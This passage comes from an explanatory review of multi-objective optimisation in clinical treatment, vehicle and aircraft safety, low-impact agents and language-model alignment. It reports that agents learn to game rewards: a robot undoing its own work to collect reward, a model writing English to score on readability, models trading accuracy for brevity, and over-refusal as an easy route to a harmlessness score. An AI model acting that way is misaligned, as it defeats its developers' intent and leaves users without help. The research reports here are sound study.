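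Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, objected that this still assumes a weighted sum. Their method requires only the size of difference that would matter to a clinician on each outcome. It recommends one treatment over another if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise, the doctor and patient choose between the two treatments.

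In CATIE, the threshold was 5 percentile points for both symptoms and weight. Among patients who had switched because of side effects, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better than the other drugs on symptoms for a typical patient but 8 points worse on weight, so the rule offered both options to everyone. Among those whose first drug had not worked, clozapine was 18.6 points better on symptoms and only 2.2 points worse on weight. The rule therefore recommended clozapine alone to most of these patients and offered both options to the lightest quarter.

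The recommendation for clozapine is based on only 56 patients. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on weight runs from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of about 3, so the true effect could well exceed the threshold, and the rule does not account for this uncertainty. The rule can also give odd results near the threshold. A drug that is 50 points better on symptoms and 5 points worse on weight leads to a choice, while one that is 5 points better and 4.9 points worse gets a firm recommendation.

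Still, offering a set of treatments protects patients from an engineer's wrong guess about their preferences. In simulations where treatments often helped one outcome and harmed the other, Laber and colleagues found that a slightly wrong weighting could do almost as badly as always picking the worse treatment from the set. But the sets can become too large to be useful, especially for early decisions. When choosing the first drug, the method keeps any option that could be right given some reasonable later choice, and in CATIE it had to consider 61,659 rules for the later choices.

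A set of options is less suitable when one objective is to avoid an acute danger. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers chronic diseases such as type 2 diabetes, in which aggressive treatment brings more benefit but also more acute adverse events. Its method maximises benefit while keeping risk below a fixed limit at every stage of treatment. A single limit on total risk could allow a very dangerous first stage if the later stages were safe.

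### What to reward in sepsis treatment

Most recent work on sepsis uses hospital records, and researchers must choose what to count as success. Survival is the obvious reward, but it is known only at the end and gives little information about which of many treatments helped. *medR* (2026) found that policies trained only on mortality had the lowest estimated returns in sepsis and ventilation tasks. Blood tests and risk scores give faster feedback, but a policy may improve these measures without improving survival.

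*Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) uses these faster signals only to rule treatments out. Its method first learns separate values for survival and each signal, and removes treatments that are poor under every weighted sum of these values. It then learns a policy from survival alone, using the remaining treatments. Survival alone is one of the weighted sums, so the best treatment for survival should remain if the estimates are accurate. On intensive-care records, the method scored higher than CQL and another standard method under WIS, though small effective samples are a problem here too.

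Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) learn the reward from doctors' notes in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They used a language model to score each patient's course from 1 to 5, based on the discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays. They then trained a second model to assign rewards to individual treatment decisions, so that patients with higher scores would have higher total rewards. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and their scores agreed with the language model's almost as closely as with one another's (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

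This approach measures aspects of recovery that survival alone does not, but it merges them into one number. An abrupt death scores 1, a prolonged death scores 2, and survival with severe lasting harm, such as a new need for dialysis, scores 3. The learning method uses the differences between scores, so moving from an abrupt death to a prolonged one counts as much as moving from a prolonged death to survival with severe lasting harm. Many patients would disagree, and the resulting policy has no weights they could change.

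Tan and colleagues evaluated the policy by comparing its recommendations with what the doctors did. The more the doctors' treatment differed from the recommendations, the fewer days patients spent free of organ support and the longer they took to recover from shock. These links were stronger than those for policies trained on other rewards, while the link with mortality was about as strong. The policies ranked in the same order when tested on the records of 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

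The comparison may favour policies that recommend little treatment. Sicker patients recover more slowly, and they also get higher doses, so their treatment differs more from what such a policy recommends. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start but not for later deterioration, and they acknowledge that the links may not be causal. They included a random policy as a check, but a policy of never treating anyone would have been a better test for this problem.

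They avoided off-policy evaluation because they considered it unsuitable for comparing policies trained on different rewards. That is a good reason not to score each policy by its own reward, but researchers could estimate survival, organ support and treatment doses separately for every policy and compare the resulting value vectors. Small effective sample sizes would be a more serious obstacle than the difference in rewards.

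### Simulated patients

Simulated patients avoid the problem of missing alternatives, but the results depend on the simulator. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) presents a simulator with 716 patient states and 25 treatments, built from the records of about 17,000 people. Its only objective is survival, which is 78% with random treatment and 88% with the best policy. The random policy effectively chooses among treatments that doctors gave at least 20 times to patients in the same state, so it is less risky than choosing among all 25. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice.

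*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients in continuous time, so a policy can also decide how long to wait before the next treatment. For sepsis, it reports organ function separately from blood lactate, which it uses to monitor safety. But the reward still combines organ function with a penalty for drugs that raise blood pressure. *MedGym* also builds models of individual patients, each from that patient's records alone. These records show only the treatments the patient received, so the model's predictions for other treatments depend heavily on its simplified equations for how the body works.

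These simulators could be most useful for checking the estimators. Researchers can run a policy many times in a simulator to find its true value. They could then generate artificial records, apply WIS and FQE to them, and measure the errors. Doing this for several weightings would show how far to trust a score like the transformer's 0.913.

### From records to patients

None of these studies reports treating patients according to a multi-objective policy. The patients in CATIE received randomly assigned drugs, and the researchers computed the policies afterwards. Tan and colleagues state that their work involved no clinical use or contact with patients.

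They suggest starting with silent deployment, in which a system makes recommendations during real care but doctors don't act on them. This would expose dangerous or impractical advice but not show whether following it helps. A randomised trial could show this, for example by comparing usual care with care in which doctors see the alternatives and their estimated effects. If patients chose different trade-offs, average survival alone would be a poor measure of success, because some might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk for a gentler treatment. The trial would have to report each objective separately and check whether patients got the trade-off they had asked for.

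## Driving and flight: giving safety priority over other objectives

A patient who accepts a higher risk for a gentler treatment bears most of that risk personally. A fast car also endangers pedestrians, who gain nothing from its speed. Engineers who design vehicles and aircraft therefore usually build in some priority for safety and don't leave the whole trade-off to the user. They have four main ways to do this:

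- Penalty: subtract a large amount for each collision and add up the objectives as usual.
- Constraint: choose the fastest policy whose collision risk stays within a limit.
- Lexicographic ordering: compare policies on safety first, and use travel time only to break exact ties.
- Threshold: compare policies on safety first, but treat all policies that meet a set standard as equally safe.

*Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (2026) defines lexicographic ordering for any number of objectives. A list of costs **u** ranks ahead of **v** if **u** has the lower cost on the highest-priority objective where the two lists differ.

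### Three policies and four rules

Suppose a taxi company can choose among three driving policies, with these invented results:

| Policy | Collisions per million trips, dry road | Collisions per million trips, heavy rain | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.00 | 3.00 | 58 |
| Medium | 1.01 | 3.03 | 30 |
| Fast | 8 | 24 | 24 |

The company sets the penalty for a collision at 500,000 minutes of travel time, which is nearly a year. The limit and the threshold are both 2 collisions per million trips. Every trip in the same weather must use the same policy. Each rule gives a different pair of results.

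| Rule | Dry road | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Fast | Medium |
| Constraint | Medium | No policy qualifies |
| Lexicographic ordering | Slow | Slow |
| Threshold | Medium | Slow |

On a dry road, this large penalty adds an average of only 4 minutes to Fast's total and half a minute to Medium's. Fast saves 6 minutes, so the method still selects it. The method would select Medium with any penalty between about 860,000 and 2.8 billion minutes, so it can work if somebody calculates the penalty from the actual risks. Crashes are also so rare that a learning program gets little feedback from them. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) proposes adding an objective for risk.

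Lexicographic ordering selects Slow because it has one fewer collision per 100 million trips than Medium. Each trip takes 28 minutes longer, which adds up to about 5,300 years of extra travel per collision avoided. To confirm that Slow is safer, the company would need about 80 billion trips under each policy, enough for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. With fewer trips, the ranking could easily be due to chance.

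The threshold avoids this problem on a dry road. But in heavy rain no policy meets the standard, so the company again gives up 28 minutes for a negligible gain. The constraint cannot be satisfied in heavy rain, which may be useful if it makes the company decide in advance when to suspend the service.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes strict priority as a series of constrained problems, in which the agent maximises the first reward, then maximises the second without giving up any of the first, and so on. The paper proves that its learning algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this sense. A small tolerance would help in both cases. If the company allowed a risk up to 5% above the lowest one attainable, it would get Medium in both kinds of weather. It would still need a separate limit for conditions in which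 even the safest policy is too dangerous.

### A weight that adjusts itself

A constrained problem has the form

maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ d

where V_R is the expected total reward, V_C is the expected total of some cost, such as collisions, and d is the limit. A common method introduces a multiplier λ, which is never negative, and combines the two:

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ(V_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the best policy is the one with the best weighted sum, with λ as the weight on collisions. After each round of training, the program changes this weight:

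λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is strictly within it.

For the taxi company on a dry road, the reward is minus the travel time and V_C is measured in collisions per million trips, so the penalty of 500,000 minutes corresponds to λ = 0.5. Fast exceeds the limit by 6, so with η = 0.05, λ rises to 0.8 and then to 1.1, which is past the point (about 0.86) where Medium becomes the better policy. Medium is 0.99 below the limit, so λ then falls by about 0.05 a round until Fast is better again. The program keeps switching between them and spends about one round in seven on Fast. If training stops on one of those rounds, the resulting policy has four times the permitted risk.

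If the company could choose a policy at random for each trip, this mixture would be optimal. It averages exactly 2 collisions per million trips and 29.2 minutes per trip instead of 30. As with random choice between reservoir policies, whoever sets the limit has to specify whether it applies to the average or to each policy in use. Engineers also use constraints with adjustable multipliers to train language models.

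### Collisions and needless alerts in the air

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is a last resort if air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. Missing or late instructions can lead to a collision, while needless instructions disrupt traffic and may make pilots distrust the system.

Engineers developed the TCAS rules by hand over several decades. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, reported that nobody could still justify some of them, and proposed computing the instructions from a Markov decision process. The result was ACAS X. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, explain how it works:

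1. A model gives the probabilities of how the two aircraft will move and how the pilots will respond to instructions.
2. Engineers assign a cost to a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They assign further costs to issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing its direction.
3. Dynamic programming calculates which instruction has the lowest expected cost in each state, and stores the answers in a table.
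4. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second and looks up the instruction. It represents its uncertainty about the state by using several weighted estimates.

The table comes from the penalty method, but the engineers also required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Whenever a version fell short, they adjusted the penalties by hand, roughly as the multiplier does automatically, and computed a new table.

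The engineers went through nine versions in fifteen months. The first had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and effectively banned any further ones by making their penalty infinite. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describe a more automated process, in which a program searches for better versions and pauses periodically for analysts to add their preferences.

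The table compares the ninth version with TCAS. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

| Measure | Result for ACAS X |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS |
| Part of the risk ratio caused by the system's own instructions | 0.81%, compared with 1.62% |
| All alerts | 59% fewer (50% in one passage of the paper) |
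| Instructions to climb or descend | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% fewer (68% in one passage) |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened alerts | 6% more |

ACAS X reduced both collision risk and alerts, so TCAS was well short of the Pareto front in these simulations. ACAS X strengthened alerts more often because it starts with the mildest instruction that seems safe. This increase breaks the rule that no measure may get worse, but it seems a reasonable exception.

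The estimated reduction in alerts may be too large. Holland and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 encounters from a programme that monitors TCAS instructions. If the programme recorded only encounters in which TCAS issued an instruction, the comparison omits those in which only ACAS X would have issued one. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports that such encounters occur. More recent figures from the aviation news service The Air Current show 65% fewer nuisance alerts but only 20% less collision risk, and are probably a better guide to the current version of ACAS X.

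The simulations also used a standard model of how pilots respond. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, only 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. Studies suggest that pilots respond more readily when they get fewer nuisance alerts. If so, reducing nuisance alerts also makes the system safer, and a model that assumes the same compliance at every alert rate underestimates this benefit.

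### An old threshold and a fatal collision

On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS warned its crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds earlier but gave no instruction to climb or descend. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the US accident investigation board, Wagner (2026) explains that TCAS suppresses these instructions below 900 feet when descending and 1,100 feet when climbing. Its designers chose these altitudes to limit nuisance alerts. One reason, according to The Air Current, was that early transponders couldn't distinguish an aircraft in flight from one waiting on the ground. Transponders improved, but the altitudes stayed the same, and ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, uses them too.

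In the presentation's simulations, lowering the cut-off for ACAS Xa to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%. That is a strong reason to reconsider the cut-off, but the presentation gives no figure for the extra nuisance alerts. An aircraft close to the runway may also be unable to climb or descend quickly enough to follow an instruction safely. Regulators need measurements of both collision risk and nuisance alerts at several altitudes before they choose a new cut-off.

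According to *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), the FAA classifies a missing or incorrect instruction as "hazardous" and a false one as "major", which is less severe.

ACAS Xa has had an FAA technical standard since February 2020, but The Air Current reported in 2026 that the agency had yet to certify a commercial version. European law has allowed airliners to use it since March 2025, but none did as of June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it doesn't expect ACAS Xa in service until 2035 to 2040, because US rules will require it only on entirely new aircraft types. The Air Current reported that Congress was considering two bills that could speed this up and that the FAA had not committed to a requirement. The version for uncrewed aircraft is closer to use. The FAA signed an order covering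 it on 26 February 2026, according to RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026), and ACSS plans to certify its own product in 2027.

### Rulebooks for driving

Drivers must follow many rules at once and sometimes have to break one, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities, so that a car breaks the less important rules first. Unlike a lexicographic ordering, it can give several rules the same priority.

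*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) gives the example of merging onto a highway. Avoiding a collision outranks keeping a three-second gap, while the gaps in front and behind may have equal priority. Each rule also has a threshold and its own measure of risk, since rare disasters may barely raise an average. Suppose one manoeuvre causes damage of 100 in one run out of a thousand and none otherwise, while another always causes damage of 0.2. The first has the lower average, 0.1 against 0.2. But if the rule uses the average of the worst 1% of runs, the first scores 10 and the second still scores 0.2.

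Learning algorithms can use such priorities to filter actions. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives for Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents an algorithm that starts with the highest-priority objectives and removes actions that do worse on them. Lower-priority objectives affect only the choice among the remaining actions. The computation grows linearly with the number of objectives, which makes the filter practical during training.

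Ranking objectives by priority doesn't always determine which action to take. Suppose accelerating into the merge risks a collision, so the filter removes that action. Braking gives a better gap in front, while holding speed gives a better gap behind. If the two gaps are equally important, the two actions are incomparable. Under this algorithm, a lower-priority objective such as comfort cannot decide between them, so the car needs some other way to choose.

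*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (November 2026) trains a driving model with a rule score that gives collisions no priority. The method samples several possible actions and scores each against the traffic rules that apply. The reward is the average score plus 0.05 times the fraction of rules satisfied. If five rules apply and every score is 0 or 1, an action that breaks only the rule against collisions earns 0.84, while one that avoids the collision but breaks two minor rules earns 0.63. The collision rule also counts for less as more rules apply, falling from half the average with two rules to a tenth with ten. A separate penalty for departing from an expert's driving should still prevent many bad choices.

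Someone also has to decide which rules take priority. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, adjusts the order to match human judgements. Its algorithm tries swapping the priorities of each pair of rule groups and keeps the swap that most improves agreement with people's choices. It repeats this until no swap helps. The result may not be the best possible order, because sometimes only two swaps together would improve agreement. The algorithm also counts all mistakes equally. If few of the examples involve danger to pedestrians, a swap that lowers the priority of pedestrian safety could still increase the number of agreements.

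Even when the rules' order of priority is agreed, the car has to act on it quickly. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) proposes a controller to do this. It uses slacks, the amounts by which the car may break each rule, and accounts for the rules' priorities.

### Priorities that change with the surroundings

The right order of objectives may also differ from place to place. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) presents a method that uses a different lexicographic ordering in each context. The method first computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere. It then combines these policies so that the action in each state comes from the policy for that state's context.

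The combined policy can trap a robot in a loop. In a warehouse, the policy for open areas might send the robot into a narrow corridor, and the policy for corridors might send it straight back out. The method therefore looks for states from which the robot can never reach its goal. It recalculates the policies for the least important contexts first and changes those for more important contexts only if necessary. If a policy without such states exists, the method finds one.

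Rustagi and colleagues tested it in three simulations. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts known, circles repaired | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Contexts known, no repair | 88.4 | 83 | 95.2 |
| Contexts learned, circles repaired | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

In the last row, the program inferred the contexts from ten expert demonstrations. The taxi's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, if that is what the published range means. The program therefore plans well when the contexts are correct but is less reliable at recognising them. In an indoor test, a small robot also did well with the repair step but never reached its goal without it.

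These tests provide little evidence about safety on real roads, because the taxi's objectives were speed, comfort and using roads suited to self-driving, and didn't include avoiding collisions. Rustagi and colleagues also compared methods by their score on the worst objective, which measures balance between objectives rather than how well a method follows a strict ordering.

Their opening example is more worrying. On a highway, the car puts travel time above safety because there are normally no pedestrians. Under a strict ordering, it would accept any increase in risk to save one second. If somebody did walk onto the highway, the ordering would be wrong when safety mattered most. A safer design would limit collision risk in every context and reorder only the lower-priority objectives. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the orderings raises ethical questions that their method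 doesn't answer.

### Side effects nobody listed

All these rules protect only the objectives that designers specify. A warehouse robot with separate scores for speed and collisions with people may still knock over a vase if no objective covers damage to objects. One response is to add a general objective for limiting the robot's impact on its surroundings.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. If R(s, x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, the penalty in state s is the average over all states x of

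max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

where b is a baseline state for comparison. If breaking the vase puts 40 out of 100 equally accessible states completely out of reach, the penalty is 0.4.

If the baseline b is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop other people from making changes, such as by eating their lunch. If b is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own good work. For example, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise method instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes a related approach that rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later.

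In 2021, Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and Bignold made low impact a separate objective in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Their method scores how far each state is from an undisturbed one and penalizes the agent by the change in that score at each step. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the difference between the scores of the first and last states. A robot that moves a chair and puts it back therefore receives no net penalty, while one that breaks a vase can't undo the penalty.

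The four rules for protecting safety also apply to impact. With strict priority for low impact, the robot may never start work, because standing still disturbs nothing. With a weighted sum, a large enough reward for the task can outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. A threshold lets the robot disturb its surroundings slightly and still do its task. Vamplew and colleagues tested several non-linear rules of this kind and found that noise in the learned estimates could cause errors, as it did for the spaceship with the 88% success limit. A small estimation error near the threshold can make the agent switch to a very different action.

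*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) later replaced the threshold with a smooth function that gives losses more weight than gains. Because the function is smooth, a small error in an estimate causes only a small change in an action's score. The new method learned faster than the threshold method in three of four test tasks and did equally well by the end of training. It also handled changes in the scale of the objectives better.

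The tests were run in small simulated worlds, where a program can easily list what has changed. On a busy road, almost everything changes constantly whatever the car does, so an engineer has to decide which changes count as impact. A measure based on displaced objects does not count the effect on a cyclist who swerves in fright and rides on.

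## Language models: training for helpfulness, harmlessness and other objectives together

A language model's answer can help the user and harm other people, as instructions for making a bomb would. Refusing avoids that risk but doesn't help a user whose question was innocent. Developers therefore train models on several objectives, usually helpfulness and harmlessness, and sometimes honesty, brevity or humour.

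### From ratings to rewards

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it in three steps:

1. Developers train the model to imitate good answers.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. The probability that raters choose answer 1 over answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.
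3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

For a request x and an answer y, the third step is to

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model from step 1, and β sets the size of the penalty. The raters can be people or another AI model. The developers described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) got their helpfulness comparisons by prompting an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

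Developers introduce several objectives at step 2 by training a separate reward model for each. Judging each objective separately also makes the raters' job clearer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked some raters for one overall preference and others for separate judgements. The raters agreed with one another 61.7% of the time on overall preference, 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety.

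The scores arrive only when an answer is complete, so developers can apply any utility function to them without tracking earlier rewards, though most use a weighted sum. Under ESR, a policy for managing a reservoir would have to track earlier rewards.

### When one reward drowns another

The weighted-sum method replaces r in step 3 with w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. The result depends heavily on the scales of the rewards. This matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each request. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number, the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

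In this invented example, harmlessness is 0 or 1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 10. The last column shows the sum of the rewards after each is rescaled separately.

| Answer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and safe | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.22 | 0.55 |
| Full and safe | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Full and harmful | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.09 | 0.34 |
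| Poor and harmful | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.53 | −2.34 |

When GRPO sums the raw rewards, it reinforces the full, harmful answer most. With separate rescaling, it reinforces the full, safe one.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of this effect in *MO-GRPO*. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence on training. Rescaling each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

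They then trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. With ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it produced simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate AI judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were rescaled separately. Two other models trained with ordinary GRPO did improve on their originals in the Japanese task, but by less than with separate rescaling.

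Summing the rewards before rescaling them also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Rescaling each reward separately gives 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish the two cases, but a model that Liu and colleagues trained this way never learned the required output format.

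Separate rescaling has a similar flaw when rewards are continuous. Two answers with harmlessness scores of 0.98 and 0.99 get the same harmlessness advantages as two with scores of 0 and 1, so a trivial difference can count as much as a serious one. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead keeps the developer's relative weights and changes only the division, which otherwise hardly reflects how rewards with small scales vary with the others.

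### When changing the weights does little

Changing the weight on a reward may have little effect on a model's behavior, even when the rewards are well scaled. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to solve mathematical problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Shortening an answer is much easier than getting it right, and the models quickly learned to sacrifice accuracy for brevity. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. On the AIME competition problems, that rate clearly rose only when the weight was cut to a quarter of its original value.

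It worked better to count the length reward only when the answer was correct. The table shows results on AIME.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Rewards summed first | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards rescaled separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Summed first, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Rescaled separately, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

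The set has only 30 problems, so a three-point gap is about one problem. But with the conditional reward, separate rescaling gave higher accuracy and fewer overlong answers on all five benchmarks tested.

A model can easily score well on harmlessness by refusing, just as it can on length by being brief. As a developer gradually lowers the weight on harmlessness, refusals may therefore stay the same at first and then change suddenly. The balance between objectives can also shift during training. *SAW* (2026) reports that equally weighted rewards level off at different speeds, and proposes changing the weights from one stage of training to the next.

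### A limit on harm

Dai and colleagues replaced the weight on harm with a limit. Their raters marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A cost model C then learned to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. With R as the helpfulness score, the problem is to

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d makes the limit stricter or looser. Training adjusts a multiplier on the cost, as in the taxi example.

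The researchers applied this method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. The share of harmful answers on their test requests fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale from chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. The researchers also collected new ratings in each round and, from the second round on, added requests designed to provoke harmful answers, so these gains don't come from the limit alone.

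A more direct test compared the first round with training on R − νC for seven fixed values of ν between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low values improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the best values, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier. A value between those tested might have done better, but using a limit has the practical advantage that developers don't have to search for a good ν.

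Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be safe, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. The average can stay within the limit even when one answer is very harmful. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies the limit when d = 0. This is again the difference between SER and ESR, and for bomb-making instructions the single answer matters more than the average.

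Later methods enforce the limit in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and aims for one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. All these methods still need an accurate measure of harm. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of answers correctly.

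### Averaging the parameters of trained models

Weighted sums and limits both produce one model for each trade-off. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a cheaper way to get many. They made copies of one model, trained each copy on a different reward, and averaged the copies' parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

Here θᵢ stands for all the parameters of the copy trained on reward i, and the shares λᵢ add up to 1. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful copy and 0.6 in the harmless one, a model with a harmlessness share of 0.25 uses 0.3. Two objectives need two training runs, and users can choose the shares afterwards.

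It isn't obvious that averaging the models' parameters should work, because a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its parameters. Rame and colleagues think it works because the copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it. Their tests on LLaMA-7B included a summarising task with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two specialised models' scores, so they did better than choosing one of the two at random for each request.

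The averaged models also did about as well as models trained separately for each weighting. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate training. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for separate training. The drawback for safety is that the averaged models were not themselves trained, so a developer has to test one before relying on it, even if both of the models it combines passed testing.

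### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the preferred one, y⁺, relative to the other, y⁻. Let Δ be how much training has increased the log-probability of y⁺ minus how much it has increased that of y⁻. DPO minimises the loss −log σ(βΔ).

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended this to several objectives. Suppose the pairs record which answer is more helpful, h is a reward model for harmlessness, and w is the weight on helpfulness. The loss becomes

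−log σ( (β/w)Δ − ((1 − w)/w)(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)) )

Suppose y⁺ scores 1 point higher than the other answer on helpfulness but 2 points lower on harmlessness. With equal weights, the average loss is lowest when βΔ = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so training favours the less helpful but safer answer.

In theory, the method finds the same models as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. In a test on 10,000 examples, it took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning, and its Pareto front was at least as good. It did somewhat better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusals are easy to find by trial and error. Each weighting still needs its own training run, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may not fit a weighted sum.

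Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, tested direct training on the newer models Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In their summarising data, the better summary was longer in 60% of pairs, so quality and brevity often conflicted. Minimising a weighted sum of the losses can then harm one objective needlessly. Suppose quality improves fastest when two parameters change by (1, 0), and brevity when they change by (−1, 1). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined change is (0.6, 0.2), which makes summaries longer. A change of (0.5, 1) would improve both quality and brevity.

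The method looks for such changes by adding a correction to the weighted direction. It caps each objective's part in the correction at the user's weight, because the correction can otherwise favour the objective the user cares about less. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved quality, but only this one also improved brevity.

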